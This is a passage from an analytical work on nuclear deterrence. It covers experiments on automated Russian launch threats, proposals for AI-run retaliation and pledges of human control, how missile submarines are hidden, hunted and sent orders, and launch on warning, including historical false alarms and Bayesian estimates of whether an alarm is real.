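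The test used an imaginary crisis in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version Putin decides whether to launch, while in the other Russian AI launches automatically if early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirm that Putin has given the order.

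The first study, in September 2023, randomly assigned 800 members of the British public to read different versions of the threat. Those who read the automated version put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than the others did, and the chance of an accidental launch 13 points higher. Twenty per cent of them strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line, compared with 10.9 per cent of the others. A second study, of about 1,060 people in February 2024, dropped a sentence stressing that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Participants again found the automated threat more credible, but the difference in willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant.

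The third study, in October 2024, surveyed 117 members of Parliament, who each read both versions in random order. For both versions, they estimated about a 39 per cent chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons, but they were about nine points less likely to support crossing the red line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that, when a computer was involved, the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

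The public found automated threats more credible and the MPs did not, but a survey of 117 MPs is a weak guide to how a cabinet would act in a real crisis. The survey also told everyone that the system was definitely on. A real government would find it hard to convince its enemy of this, because an enemy cannot see software in the way that one driver can see another throw away a steering wheel.

The results have less bearing on retaliation after a decapitation strike. Few people doubt that a country would want to hit back after a nuclear attack on its capital, but it might no longer be able to, and the experiment did not test whether it could.

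### The proposal for an American Dead Hand

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed in 2019 that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". As Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) summarise the argument in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, hypersonic missiles, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave a president less time to respond, so a first strike might cripple the command system before he can give an order. In their view, an automated system would ensure retaliation and so discourage the attack. Schwartz and Horowitz note that Lowther and McGiffin have since repeated the case.

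Critics reply that such a system could fail, and that nobody could test it properly. Engineers have almost no data on real nuclear attacks to train it on. Machine-learning systems are also harder to inspect than the fixed rules of something like Perimeter. War on the Rocks cites the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who in 1983 judged a computer's warning of American missiles to be false partly because it showed so few. An automated system might lack the background knowledge to see why that was suspicious. Keeping an officer in the chain would help less if he had learned to trust the machine. Hackers might also trigger or disable the system. Even Cox and Williams, who think AI can make nuclear forces safer in other ways, want a human to decide on targeting and use.

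Lowther and McGiffin are right that a short warning time is dangerous. But the United States has SSBNs at sea that do not have to fire within minutes, so getting a valid order to them after an attack matters much more than deciding quickly. Better communications and protected successors can make that possible without letting a computer start a war. The case for automation would be stronger for a state without such submarines, although that state would probably also have worse sensors to feed the computer.

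### Pledges to keep humans in control

On 16 November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the two countries had not made this statement before. Dawn reported that China's official summary made the same point. Britain and France have also made some form of public commitment, but Schwartz and Horowitz found none from Russia. India told a UN committee in October 2026 that humans should take the decision, according to The Tribune's *India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans*.

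Governments have been less willing to accept limits that go beyond the decision to fire. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against. The American, British and French votes did not strictly contradict those countries' own pledges, which concern only the decision to fire, because the resolution covered the whole command system, including warning and communications.

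These pledges permit almost everything described above, because Eisenhower's generals, a British submarine commander and the officer in the Perimeter bunker are all human. A government could keep its pledge even if an officer had only two minutes to approve a computer's recommendation. The Arms Control Association, in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, calls the principle of a "human in the loop" necessary but insufficient, because states have not agreed on definitions, rules or ways to hold each other to account.

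Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, citing the South China Morning Post, reported talks between the three countries on a joint commitment at a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026. Satellites can count silos but cannot inspect software, so the article describes physical safeguards, such as one-way data links and two-key mechanical locks. Inspectors could check these much more easily than computer code, but only if governments let them into some of their most secret sites.

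## How missile submarines hide, are hunted and receive orders

An SSBN can wait for weeks after an attack before it fires, but only if the enemy cannot find it and a valid order can reach it. Both conditions depend largely on which signals can travel through seawater.

### Why submarine hunters listen

Seawater conducts electricity, so it absorbs radio waves, and a radar beam fades within centimetres of the surface. Blue-green light goes further, but even in very clear water little remains after 100 or 200 metres. Sound can travel for hundreds of kilometres.

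A hunter can send out a pulse of sound and wait for an echo (active sonar) or simply listen (passive sonar). Others can hear the pulse from much further away than the hunter can hear the echo, so active sonar gives the hunter away. Attack submarines, which hunt ships and other submarines and carry no ballistic missiles, therefore mostly listen. Engineers use the passive sonar equation to estimate whether a listener will hear a submarine:

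signal excess = SL − TL − (NL − AG) − DT

- SL, the source level, is how loud the submarine is close up.
- TL, the transmission loss, is how much the sound weakens on its way.
- NL, the noise level, is the background noise from ships, waves and animals.
- AG, the array gain, is how much of that noise a long row of underwater microphones can reject by listening in one direction.
- DT, the detection threshold, is how far the signal must stand out from the remaining noise before the system reports a contact.

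Detection is likely when the result is above zero. All the terms are in decibels, a scale on which each increase of 10 multiplies the power by ten. Suppose the source level is 130, the noise level 70, the array gain 20 and the threshold 5. The listener can then tolerate a loss of 130 − 70 + 20 − 5 = 75 decibels. If the sound spreads evenly in all directions, it loses that much in about 5.6 kilometres. Making the submarine 10 decibels quieter cuts the range to about 1.8 kilometres.

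The range at which a submarine can be detected can depend as much on the sea as on the submarine. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, cites measurements from the deep South China Sea in which background noise varied by a factor of 100, or 20 decibels, between winter and summer. In one example, 20 decibels of extra noise would cut the detection range from 5.6 kilometres to 560 metres. Near Hainan Island, where China bases SSBNs, a small change in direction can alter the transmission loss by 20 to 30 decibels. Submarines also make more noise as they go faster. Chinese naval researchers estimated that an American towed array in the Miyako Strait, near Okinawa, would detect a slow submarine at 1 to 6 kilometres and a fast one at 4 to 49 kilometres.

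As with missile warning, a lower detection threshold catches more real targets but also produces more false alarms. If a sensor network makes a million decisions an hour and wrongly reports a submarine once in a million, it produces 24 false contacts a day, which may be more than the number of real SSBNs at sea. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes fail to hear each other. In 2009 the British SSBN *Vanguard* and the French SSBN *Le Triomphant* collided in the Atlantic.

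### The arithmetic of a search

A submarine that escapes its pursuer soon becomes very hard to find again. At 5 knots it can travel 120 nautical miles in a day, so a day after the last contact it could be anywhere in a circle of

π × 120² ≈ 45,000 square nautical miles

After two days the area is four times as large. Even if each nuclear explosion destroyed every submarine within 5 kilometres, an attacker would need more than 1,900 warheads to cover the first day's circle, which is more than the United States has deployed.

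Stefanick works through a hypothetical search of a Russian or Chinese patrol area of about 3 million square kilometres. Five SSBNs each patrol a separate fifth of the area, and two American attack submarines search each fifth. The attack submarines move at 10 kilometres an hour and detect every SSBN within 10 kilometres, with no false alarms and no interference from the defender. Each attack submarine covers 200 square kilometres an hour, so all ten together need about 63 days to search the whole area.

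If the SSBNs kept still, the search would certainly find them in that time. But they move, and may drift into water that the searchers have already covered. The chance of finding a particular boat in *t* days is then roughly

P = 1 − e^(−t/63)

The hunter needs about 180 days to have a 95 per cent chance of finding any given boat. The chance of having found all five is about 10 per cent after 60 days and only 77 per cent after 180, even though these assumptions are very generous to the hunter. The hunter must also follow each boat it finds until it has found the others.

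A disarming strike needs all the boats at once. If the attacker tracks each of five SSBNs with 90 per cent reliability, and the successes are independent, the chance of having all five at the chosen moment is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

An attacker needs about a 98 per cent chance of destroying each of five submarines to have a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all. An American SSBN carries about 90 warheads on average, so missing one boat could be disastrous for the attacker.

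Assuming that each boat is found or missed independently lowers the attacker's calculated chance of finding them all. If a single new sensor had a 90 per cent chance of exposing the whole fleet and otherwise exposed none of it, the chance of finding all five boats would be 90 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for five independent searches. A general breakthrough in sensing would therefore be more dangerous than five separate pursuits with the same individual odds.

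### American tracking of Soviet submarines

The United States largely avoided this search problem during much of the Cold War by listening from the seabed, where its navy laid long arrays of underwater microphones from the 1950s in a network called SOSUS. According to *The Third Battle* (Cote, 2000), these arrays were good at detecting the first nuclear submarines, whose engines and propellers produced steady tones. In 1961 arrays off the American east coast tracked the *George Washington*, the first American SSBN, across the Atlantic to Britain. In July 1962 an array off Barbados detected a Soviet nuclear submarine as it passed between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom.

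Soviet submarines based in the Arctic had to pass through gaps like this one to reach the open Atlantic, but those based on the Kamchatka Peninsula could sail straight into the Pacific. The US Navy placed arrays along such routes wherever geography allowed, and sent aircraft and attack submarines to pursue the contacts. By 1981, public descriptions of SOSUS listed 36 installations. American attack submarines also waited near Soviet ports and followed SSBNs as they left, which avoided having to search for them. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, later said "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". He believed that the navy could have done something "quite serious" to the Soviet SSBN force at very short notice.

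Jeremiah's account is strong evidence that hunters can follow noisy missile submarines for long periods, but weaker evidence that the United States could have destroyed them all, because nobody ever tested the attack itself. A Soviet government that feared an attack could also have sent more boats to sea.

Longer-range missiles weakened the advantage first. The Soviet Delta class, which entered service from 1973, carried missiles with a range of 3,500 to 4,500 miles. These boats could hit the United States from Arctic waters near home without crossing the SOSUS barriers. Then, in the mid-1980s, the Soviet navy deployed its first truly quiet nuclear submarines. John Walker, an American naval communications specialist who spied for Moscow from the late 1960s until 1985, had helped show the Soviet navy how badly it needed them.

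American officials had expected the Soviet Union to catch up sooner. Robert Morse, an assistant secretary of the navy, told Congress in 1965 that there was "no real magic" in making submarines quiet. According to Cote, quieting them took years of careful attention to pumps, mountings and pipes. Other countries could do the same work, and Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain its old acoustic advantage over Russia or establish one over China.

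### Open oceans and bastions

American SSBNs protect themselves mainly by patrolling a vast area of ocean, and can range over tens of millions of square kilometres without escorts. They are also probably the quietest in the world. Stefanick's ten searchers would need about ten times as long to search an area ten times as large. The 14 *Ohio*-class boats are ageing, and the navy has made their replacement, the *Columbia* class, its highest shipbuilding priority.

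Britain also hides its SSBNs in the open ocean, but it normally has only one of its four at sea. An attacker would therefore need to track only one boat, and a 90 per cent chance of tracking it would be a 90 per cent chance of tracking every British SSBN at sea. The most dangerous part of a British patrol is probably the departure from Scotland, because the crew of a hostile submarine would know roughly where to wait. Navies search behind their own SSBNs to remove any followers, which the CIA called "delousing".

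Russia and China rely more on bastions, which are patrol areas near home that their own forces defend. Russia's are in the Arctic (the Barents and Kara Seas) and the Pacific (the Sea of Okhotsk). China's probably include parts of the South China Sea and the Yellow Sea. Air defences keep hostile aircraft away, while mines, seabed sensors, ships and attack submarines guard against hostile submarines. The defender can use active sonar freely because it does not need to hide its presence.

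In a bastion, each side tries to find the other's submarines first. If the defender finds intruders at an average rate *a*, and an intruder finds SSBNs at an average rate *b*, the chance that the defender finds the intruder first is a/(a + b). With enough sensors to make *a* three times as large as *b*, that chance is 75 per cent. Even if the intruder finds an SSBN first, the SSBN can lead it past a field of sensors. Russia has also advertised Surrogat, a large underwater drone that can imitate a submarine and has a stated range of about 1,400 kilometres. It is not clear whether the navy uses it.

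This protection uses ships that could otherwise fight elsewhere. Bastions suit some fleets better than others. Russia has 13 SSBNs and is replacing its older boats with the quieter Borei class. China's six carry fewer missiles and have been noisier. American naval intelligence judged in 2009 that China's Jin class was easier to detect than Russia's Akula attack submarines, although Chinese sources have claimed it is about as quiet as the American Los Angeles class. James Fanell, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that Chinese SSBNs were "not so loud" that the navy could be sure of finding them once a crisis began.

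China's older submarine missile, the JL-2, could not reach the continental United States from Chinese coastal waters. The newer JL-3 can probably reach part of it from China's northern coastal waters, so China has much less reason to risk sending its submarines through the straits into the Pacific.

India is at an earlier stage, having commissioned its first SSBN, INS *Arihant*, in 2016 and a second in 2024. *Arihant*'s first missile had a range of only about 750 kilometres, so the boat would have had to approach an enemy coast to be useful. A newer missile, the K-4, flies about 3,500 kilometres and could reach Pakistan and much of China from the Bay of Bengal. But a fleet this small cannot easily keep a boat at sea all the time, because submarines need long periods of maintenance. When no boat is at sea, an attacker may be able to destroy the whole force in port.

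### Getting an order to a submarine

A submerged submarine is hard to contact because ordinary radio does not reach it, and raising a mast or transmitting a reply risks revealing its position. Navies therefore broadcast orders, which the submarine receives without replying. They use very low frequencies (VLF), between 3 and 30 kilohertz, which penetrate roughly 10 to 20 metres of seawater. The submarine can stay deeper if it trails a long wire or a buoy near the surface to pick up the signal.

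Cutting a radio signal's frequency to a hundredth lets it reach about ten times as deep in seawater, but greatly reduces how much information it can carry. Until 2004 the United States ran a 76-hertz transmitter that could reach submarines more than 100 metres down. It took minutes to send a few letters, so it served mainly to tell a submarine to come up and listen for a longer message.

VLF waves are many kilometres long and need enormous antennas. The American station at Cutler, Maine, has towers up to about 300 metres high. An attacker knows where such stations are and could destroy each one with a single warhead. The main American safeguard against this is the E-6B relay aircraft, which reels out a wire about 8 kilometres long and flies in a tight circle so that the wire hangs almost straight down and can work as a VLF antenna. Russia also has relay aircraft. Gottemoeller notes in *The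 Standstill Conundrum* that Russia and China can also rely on land-based mobile missiles, whose crews are much easier to reach than submarines.

If the broadcasts stop, the crew does not know why at first. A transmitter may have failed, or the submarine's antenna may be damaged. The crew can try other stations and frequencies, and eventually come close to the surface to receive satellite signals. The detailed procedures are secret, but silence does not give an American crew the authority to fire. Since the late 1990s, American crews have also needed a code, sent with the order, to open a safe containing a key required for launch. A British commander can consult the prime minister's letter of last resort.

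An American SSBN in this position would keep hiding and listening, and an order could still reach it. If the surviving authorities had only a 10 per cent chance each day of getting an order through, they would have about a 96 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 30 days. An attacker who wants to escape retaliation therefore has to block every communication route for as long as the submarine can stay at sea. This calculation assumes that someone with the authority to order a launch is still alive, so permanent arrangements for protecting successors are as important to the SSBN force as its radio links.

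### Wakes, lasers, magnets and drones

Submarines disturb the sea in ways other than making sound, and navies have tried for decades to use these disturbances to find them. The Naval Submarine League's *Nonacoustic Means of Submarine Detection* explains that a useful system has to both detect a disturbance and distinguish it from similar natural ones. Most proposed methods have more trouble distinguishing the disturbance than detecting it.

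Synthetic aperture radar on satellites combines many echoes into a detailed image. It can sometimes detect the faint pattern that a submarine's wake makes on the surface, though it cannot detect the submarine itself underwater. In both Chinese simulations and published American work, the chance of detection falls sharply when the submarine is slow or deep, or when the wind is strong. An SSBN on patrol normally moves slowly and stays deep, so this method is a greater danger to an attack submarine moving fast through shallow water.

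Lidar uses laser pulses in place of radio waves. A satellite in low orbit moves at about 7,000 metres a second, and Stefanick assumes it needs at least three pulses across a submarine 10 metres wide. That takes about 2,000 pulses a second. At 1 joule per pulse, the laser needs 2 kilowatts to scan a single line of ocean under the satellite. On the same assumptions, covering a strip 10 kilometres wide with lines 10 metres apart would need about 2 megawatts. Clouds block the beam, and over the Taiwan Strait they cover between half and four-fifths of the sky. Any object of about the right size, including a cheap decoy, would produce a false contact.

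A steel hull also distorts the Earth's magnetic field, but an aircraft can usually detect this only within about a kilometre. The effect falls with the cube of distance, so doubling the range requires a sensor eight times as sensitive. Some researchers claim that quantum magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields through their effects on atoms, could work at 6 kilometres. That would require a sensor 216 times as sensitive, which would also pick up many more natural disturbances and decoys. Gottemoeller had long doubted that anyone could make the sea transparent, but quantum sensing made her less sure. A range of 6 kilometres would help most with guarding a strait or a bastion and would do little for a search of the Pacific.

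Underwater drones could in principle follow SSBNs, which would avoid repeated searches. A Chinese study estimated that one large drone could travel about 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 kilometres an hour if it had an improved power source. That is about 12 and a half days of travel, while an SSBN can stay out for more than two months, so drones would have to take over from each other wherever the submarine went. If each drone can call another from 10 kilometres away, keeping one within reach across 10 million square kilometres takes about 100,000 drones. Halving the distance raises the number to 400,000. A signal loud enough to carry 10 kilometres could also warn the SSBN.

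AI can help merge weak signals from many sensors. Stefanick found that it worked best when engineers combined it with knowledge of ocean physics, but that its performance still declined as the signal weakened relative to the noise. A tracking program also has to decide which contacts belong to the same submarine, and above a certain density of false alarms it can lose the real target even with unlimited computing power.

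AI has improved considerably since he reviewed it, so his account of its performance may be out of date. But better analysis cannot recover information that no sensor collected. The defender can also use AI, and has an advantage in its home waters, where it can record the background noise for years and knows where its own submarines were. It can also deceive the hunter cheaply, for example by playing a recording of an SSBN through an underwater loudspeaker.

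Stefanick concludes that American SSBNs at sea are "essentially invulnerable" and will probably remain so for at least 20 years. He is less certain about Russian and Chinese boats, which could be in danger if the United States assigned enough attack submarines to follow them from the start of a crisis. He relies on open sources, and a government with a secret detection method would try hard to keep it out of them. But a system that covered whole oceans would need many satellites or drones, which would be difficult to hide.

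### Pimpale's case that AI makes the search affordable

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that cost has been the main obstacle to tracking submarines. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford dense constellations of radar and lidar satellites. He says some lidar could detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather, even if they were stationary. The satellites would reveal positions only temporarily, so underwater drones with better autonomy would track the submarines continuously. A rival without the same AI could not afford to keep up.

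This is a serious reply to part of Stefanick's argument, because some of the obstacles he describes are financial. If a tracking drone cost $1 million, 100,000 of them would cost $100 billion. At $100,000 each, they would cost $10 billion, which a superpower could easily afford. A bastion of 3 million square kilometres would need only about 30,000 drones.

The tenfold saving is doubtful, however. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development and 21 to 22 per cent on administration and sales. If AI eliminated all this spending, the total would fall by a factor of only two or three. To reach ten, AI would also have to cut production costs by about 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale thinks much of that cost could be cut too, since a satellite component that sells for over $100,000 may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth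 of parts. That may be true of satellites made in small numbers, but it is less convincing for a vast fleet of drones that people have to charge, repair and replace at sea.

Cheaper hardware would not remove cloud cover or strengthen the wake of a slow, deep submarine. Pimpale assumes the defender is too poor to respond, but some of the best responses, such as noisemakers and decoys, are much simpler than the search system. The most likely victim would be a small fleet in a confined area, facing an enemy that could also control the sea and air above it. For the American fleet, Stefanick's conclusion seems much better supported.

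### Hunting SSBNs in a conventional war

Sinking even some of a country's SSBNs can make a war more dangerous. In a 1982 article on NATO's northern flank, and later in his book *Inadvertent Escalation*, the political scientist Barry Posen argued that conventional naval operations could threaten Soviet nuclear forces even if no one had decided to start a nuclear war. NATO might send attack submarines into northern waters to stop Soviet submarines from reaching Atlantic convoys. Some of the boats they sank could be SSBNs, because a crew cannot always identify a submarine's type from a faint noise. Soviet leaders, with poor information and mounting losses, might conclude that NATO was preparing a disarming strike.

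The United States then made threatening the SSBNs an explicit aim. The Maritime Strategy, which the navy published in 1986, said that American attack submarines would enter the bastions and attack SSBNs during the conventional phase of a war. Supporters expected this to keep Soviet ships and submarines busy near home, and hoped that a steady loss of nuclear weapons would persuade Moscow to end the war. The Naval Submarine League's review of Stefanick's 1987 book, *Strategic Antisubmarine Warfare and Naval Strategy*, lists another advantage, that crews would no longer have to distinguish SSBNs from other submarines. This made the crews' job easier, but it also removed a distinction that might have reassured Moscow.

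Losing submarines every week in effect raises W, the harm a government suffers by waiting, in the threshold formula from the earlier chapter on first strikes. With F at 45 and S at 100, raising W from 0 to 30 lowers the threshold for striking first from 45 to about 21 per cent. The Soviet government might have responded less drastically, for instance by using nuclear weapons only against NATO's submarines, but that would still have started a nuclear war.

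The danger may have been smaller than this suggests. Soviet planners had built the bastions because they expected such attacks, so losing some SSBNs would not necessarily have surprised them. They also had most of their long-range warheads on land. It is impossible to know whether they would have accepted the losses calmly, but making a war plan depend on their doing so seems reckless. Posen's argument applies most strongly to a state that keeps nearly all of its retaliatory force at sea.

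The US Navy no longer emphasises this mission in its public strategy, though it has not clearly given it up. In 2018 the head of Pacific Command, Admiral Harry Harris, said that an armed Chinese SSBN "must be countered". Fanell wanted an attack submarine to follow every Chinese SSBN on patrol, ready to sink it if it tried to launch. This would be hard to sustain. The United States had 96 attack submarines in 1985 but only 50 in 2022, about half of them in the Pacific. If each could spend a third of its time on this mission, following five SSBNs continuously would take 15 submarines. In a war over Taiwan the navy would badly need those submarines to sink Chinese ships and protect its own.

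China's SSBNs and attack submarines also share some waters, so a campaign against the attack submarines could destroy SSBNs by mistake. Stefanick cites David Logan's suggestion that the United States might limit anti-submarine operations against Chinese SSBNs, even if this somewhat reduced its conventional advantage.

### Whether patrol sanctuaries would help

Since the 1970s, arms-control specialists have proposed a more formal version of this restraint. Two nuclear powers would agree on ocean areas where each side's SSBNs could patrol and the other side would not hunt them. If both sides kept to the agreement, a conventional war at sea would be much less likely to threaten either side's ability to retaliate.

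The most important violations of the agreement would be the hardest to detect, because a quiet attack submarine could enter a sanctuary without the owner noticing. A sanctuary could also make the SSBNs easier to find if the agreement collapsed. The ten searchers that need 63 days to cover 3 million square kilometres could cover a 300,000-square-kilometre sanctuary in about six. Sanctuaries would suit the United States poorly, because its SSBNs are safe when they can go almost anywhere. They would be more useful to Russia and China, which already keep their SSBNs in bastions.

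A sanctuary would also protect any attack submarines and warships that sheltered in it between raids. The United States would be very unlikely to promise to stay out of the South China Sea, where China's neighbours have competing claims and the United States insists on its right to sail. Russia's Arctic bastion is subject to fewer such disputes, but NATO would still worry about submarines leaving it to attack Atlantic shipping.

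Quiet restraint by one side looks more practical than a treaty. The United States could stop following SSBNs in certain areas during peacetime, and plan to attack submarines in wartime mainly when they leave the bastions or threaten U.S. ships. The other side could not fully verify this, but it would lose fewer SSBNs in a conventional war, and its leaders would have less reason to fear that they were about to lose the rest.

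## Launching on warning and the risk of false alarms

A submarine crew can wait weeks for an order to retaliate, but the people who would send it may not survive the first half hour of a nuclear war. A government that doubts its command system would survive an attack therefore has a reason to order retaliation before the warheads land, while its leaders are alive and its transmitters still work. Strategists call this launch on warning. It also gets missiles out of their silos before the attack can destroy them.

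Blair, the former missile officer, thought that worry about the command system came first. He says that American planners of the 1960s designed the president's fast launch procedure to get round the threat that new Soviet missiles posed to command posts, and that the threat to silos followed soon after. As a support officer for the Looking Glass command aircraft, he learned of studies predicting that the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions would leave its pilots unable to steer within minutes. (The Pentagon has since protected its command aircraft against this.)

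Launching on warning lowers an attacker's chance of escaping retaliation, much as delegating launch authority in advance does. Blair reports that President Bill Clinton quietly rolled back this predelegation around 1993, which left the United States more dependent on launching in time.

### The minutes available

Blair's timeline for an American response to a Russian ICBM attack starts when the first Russian missile leaves the ground.

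| Minutes | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–1 | Satellites detect the heat of the missile engines |
| By 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in an attack |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call his advisers |
| 9–10 | An officer briefs the president on the threat and his options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight |
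| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | He proves his identity, and the Pentagon sends the launch order |
| 20–22 | Crews check the order and unlock the missiles |
| 22–27 | American ICBMs leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to land |

The president has about six minutes to decide whether to launch. According to Blair, Ronald Reagan was appalled by this and Barack Obama thought it was crazy. American submarines would not fire until 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch. The president has to decide quickly so that the silo missiles can be launched before they are destroyed, and so that an order can be sent while that is still possible.

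A missile from a nearby submarine might take 10 to 15 minutes to reach Washington. In Blair's timeline, assessing the warning takes four minutes, briefing the president takes one, and sending and checking the order takes five. A 15-minute flight leaves five minutes to reach the president and let him decide, steps that can take 12 minutes in an ICBM attack. A 10-minute flight leaves none. Missiles aimed at the silos, which are far inland, would take longer to arrive, but Washington would already have been destroyed. Launch on warning therefore works worst against a decapitation strike from the sea, although fear of decapitation is a large part of why it exists. A stealthy cruise missile might not be detected before it explodes.

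### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at Cheyenne Mountain, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command showed a massive Soviet missile attack because somebody had fed data from a training exercise into the live warning system. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly, found that none of them had detected any missiles, and called off the alarm within minutes. Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft had already taken off, though the president was not on board. Hays notes that officers held a threat assessment conference but did not go on to a missile attack conference, the stage at which commanders begin to coordinate a response.

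Early on 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing, command posts had different figures on their screens, and the warning stations reported no missiles. A computer chip worth less than a dollar had failed and was putting random 2s into messages that should have shown zero missiles.

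On 26 September 1983, at a time when Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack, a Soviet satellite reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. It had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and the ground radars showed nothing, although real missiles would not have come into their view for several more minutes.

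On 25 January 1995, Russian radar detected a rocket rising off the coast of Norway. It carried instruments to study the northern lights, but on radar it resembled a missile from an American submarine. A single missile could have opened an attack, since a nuclear explosion high above Russia might blind its radars. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The alarm ended after several minutes, when officers could see that the rocket would land outside Russia. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crew. Some specialists doubt that Russia came anywhere near launching.

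The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 came from faults in the computers that handled the sensors' reports. The American rule that two kinds of sensor must agree would not have exposed these errors if officers had looked only at their screens. They found the errors by checking with the sensor stations. In 1983 and 1995 the sensors detected something real, and people had to work out what it was. Petrov's reasoning that a real attack would involve more than a few missiles was sensible for a full-scale attack, but a decapitation strike might begin with only a few.

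Blair says that in the two scariest American episodes, the warning crews were fired immediately because they took eight minutes to cancel the alarm, when the rules allowed three. Newer missiles can change direction in flight, which makes their targets hard to predict. Blair adds that officers have since notified both George W. Bush and Obama of possible threats in real time, based on ambiguous warnings, and that this never happened during the Cold War.

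### How a crisis changes the meaning of an alarm

How far a government should believe an alarm depends on how likely an attack seemed before it. Let p be the chance of an attack on a given day and f the chance of a false alarm that day. If the sensors never miss a real attack, Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is real:

P = p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose an early-warning system raises one false alarm every 1,000 days on average. In a calm period, when the chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000 a day, an alarm has only about a 1 per cent chance of being real. If a crisis raises the daily chance of an attack to 1 in 100, the same alarm has about a 91 per cent chance of being real. The chance of at least one false alarm during a two-week crisis is about 1.4 per cent, and officers would find such an alarm very hard to dismiss.

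A second kind of sensor helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. If it wrongly confirms only one false alarm in 1,000, its confirmation raises the probability that a calm-day alarm is real from 1 to 91 per cent. A failure to confirm is harder to interpret. If the second sensor detects nine out of ten real attacks, an alarm in the crisis that it fails to confirm still has about a 50 per cent chance of being real.

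None of the four alarms came during an acute confrontation between the superpowers. The officers who dismissed them had good reason to think an attack unlikely, so their decisions are only weak evidence that others would dismiss a false alarm in a crisis.

Even a 91 per cent chance that the attack is real seems too low to justify launching. The thresholds in the chapter on first strikes compared attacking with being attacked, but a launch on warning does not stop the warheads already on their way. It might destroy some of the enemy's remaining weapons, and it carries out the promised retaliation, but the government would be taking a 9 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake.

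### American and Russian practice

The United States deliberately keeps its plans vague. Hays lists three possibilities: launching on warning, launching after the first explosions, and waiting until the attack is over. American war plans include elements of all three. In 2013 Obama directed the Pentagon to rely less on launch on warning but to keep it available, and that guidance was still in force when Blair wrote in 2020.

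In practice the president might find it hard to wait. General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, said that official policy assumed the country could absorb a first wave of attacks, but the military built a system that drove the president to launch before the first wave arrived. People who play the president in exercises complain of the same pressure. Haste can also produce the wrong response to a real attack. A retired general told Blair that in one exercise Jimmy Carter reacted angrily to a limited Soviet strike and ordered a massive strike in return, which would have made an all-out Soviet reply almost certain.

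Russia is more open about the option. Its published nuclear doctrine allows it to use nuclear weapons on receiving reliable information that ballistic missiles are attacking its territory or its allies. Its sensors have been less dependable than the American ones. By early 2015 the last of its old warning satellites had stopped working, and Russia relied on radars alone until it launched a replacement that November. Radars detect an ICBM only partway through its flight, so relying on them alone left less time to respond and no other kind of sensor to check a warning against. Perimeter gives Russian leaders some reason to wait before launching, if they trust it.

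### China's early-warning counterstrike

For decades China planned to retaliate after absorbing an attack, so it had little use for warning. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) noted that people had been speculating for about a decade about whether China would build a warning system, which could serve missile defence as well as launch on warning.

China now has a missile-warning system and appears to be preparing to launch on warning, a posture it calls "early warning counterstrike". According to the Pentagon's December 2025 report, summarised by Erickson (2025), China can detect an ICBM within 90 seconds and issue an alert within three to four minutes. The report also found, according to the Heritage Foundation, that in December 2024 China fired several ICBMs in quick succession from a training centre, as it would have to do in a counterstrike. The Pentagon thinks China has loaded missiles into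 more than 100 of its new silos.

Defence24's *Launch on warning* gives estimates of three to five Chinese warning satellites. With so few, losing one could blind the system, although the Pentagon thinks China probably added two in 2024 and early 2025. *Launch on warning* also cites a 2025 study by David Logan and Phillip Saunders, who counted at least seven large radars. The radars reportedly have a range of about 4,000 kilometres. An ICBM covers that distance in about nine and a half minutes, so a commander near the radar who waits for radar confirmation of a satellite warning has less than ten minutes left.

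It is uncertain how much of the force could launch in that time. Kristensen and Korda count only about 34 Chinese warheads as deployed, and a missile in a silo is no use for such a counterstrike if its warhead is in storage. The Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) warns more generally against worst-case readings, such as the belief that China has abandoned its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. A counterstrike launched while enemy missiles are in flight arguably keeps that promise, but one launched on a false alarm would break it by accident.

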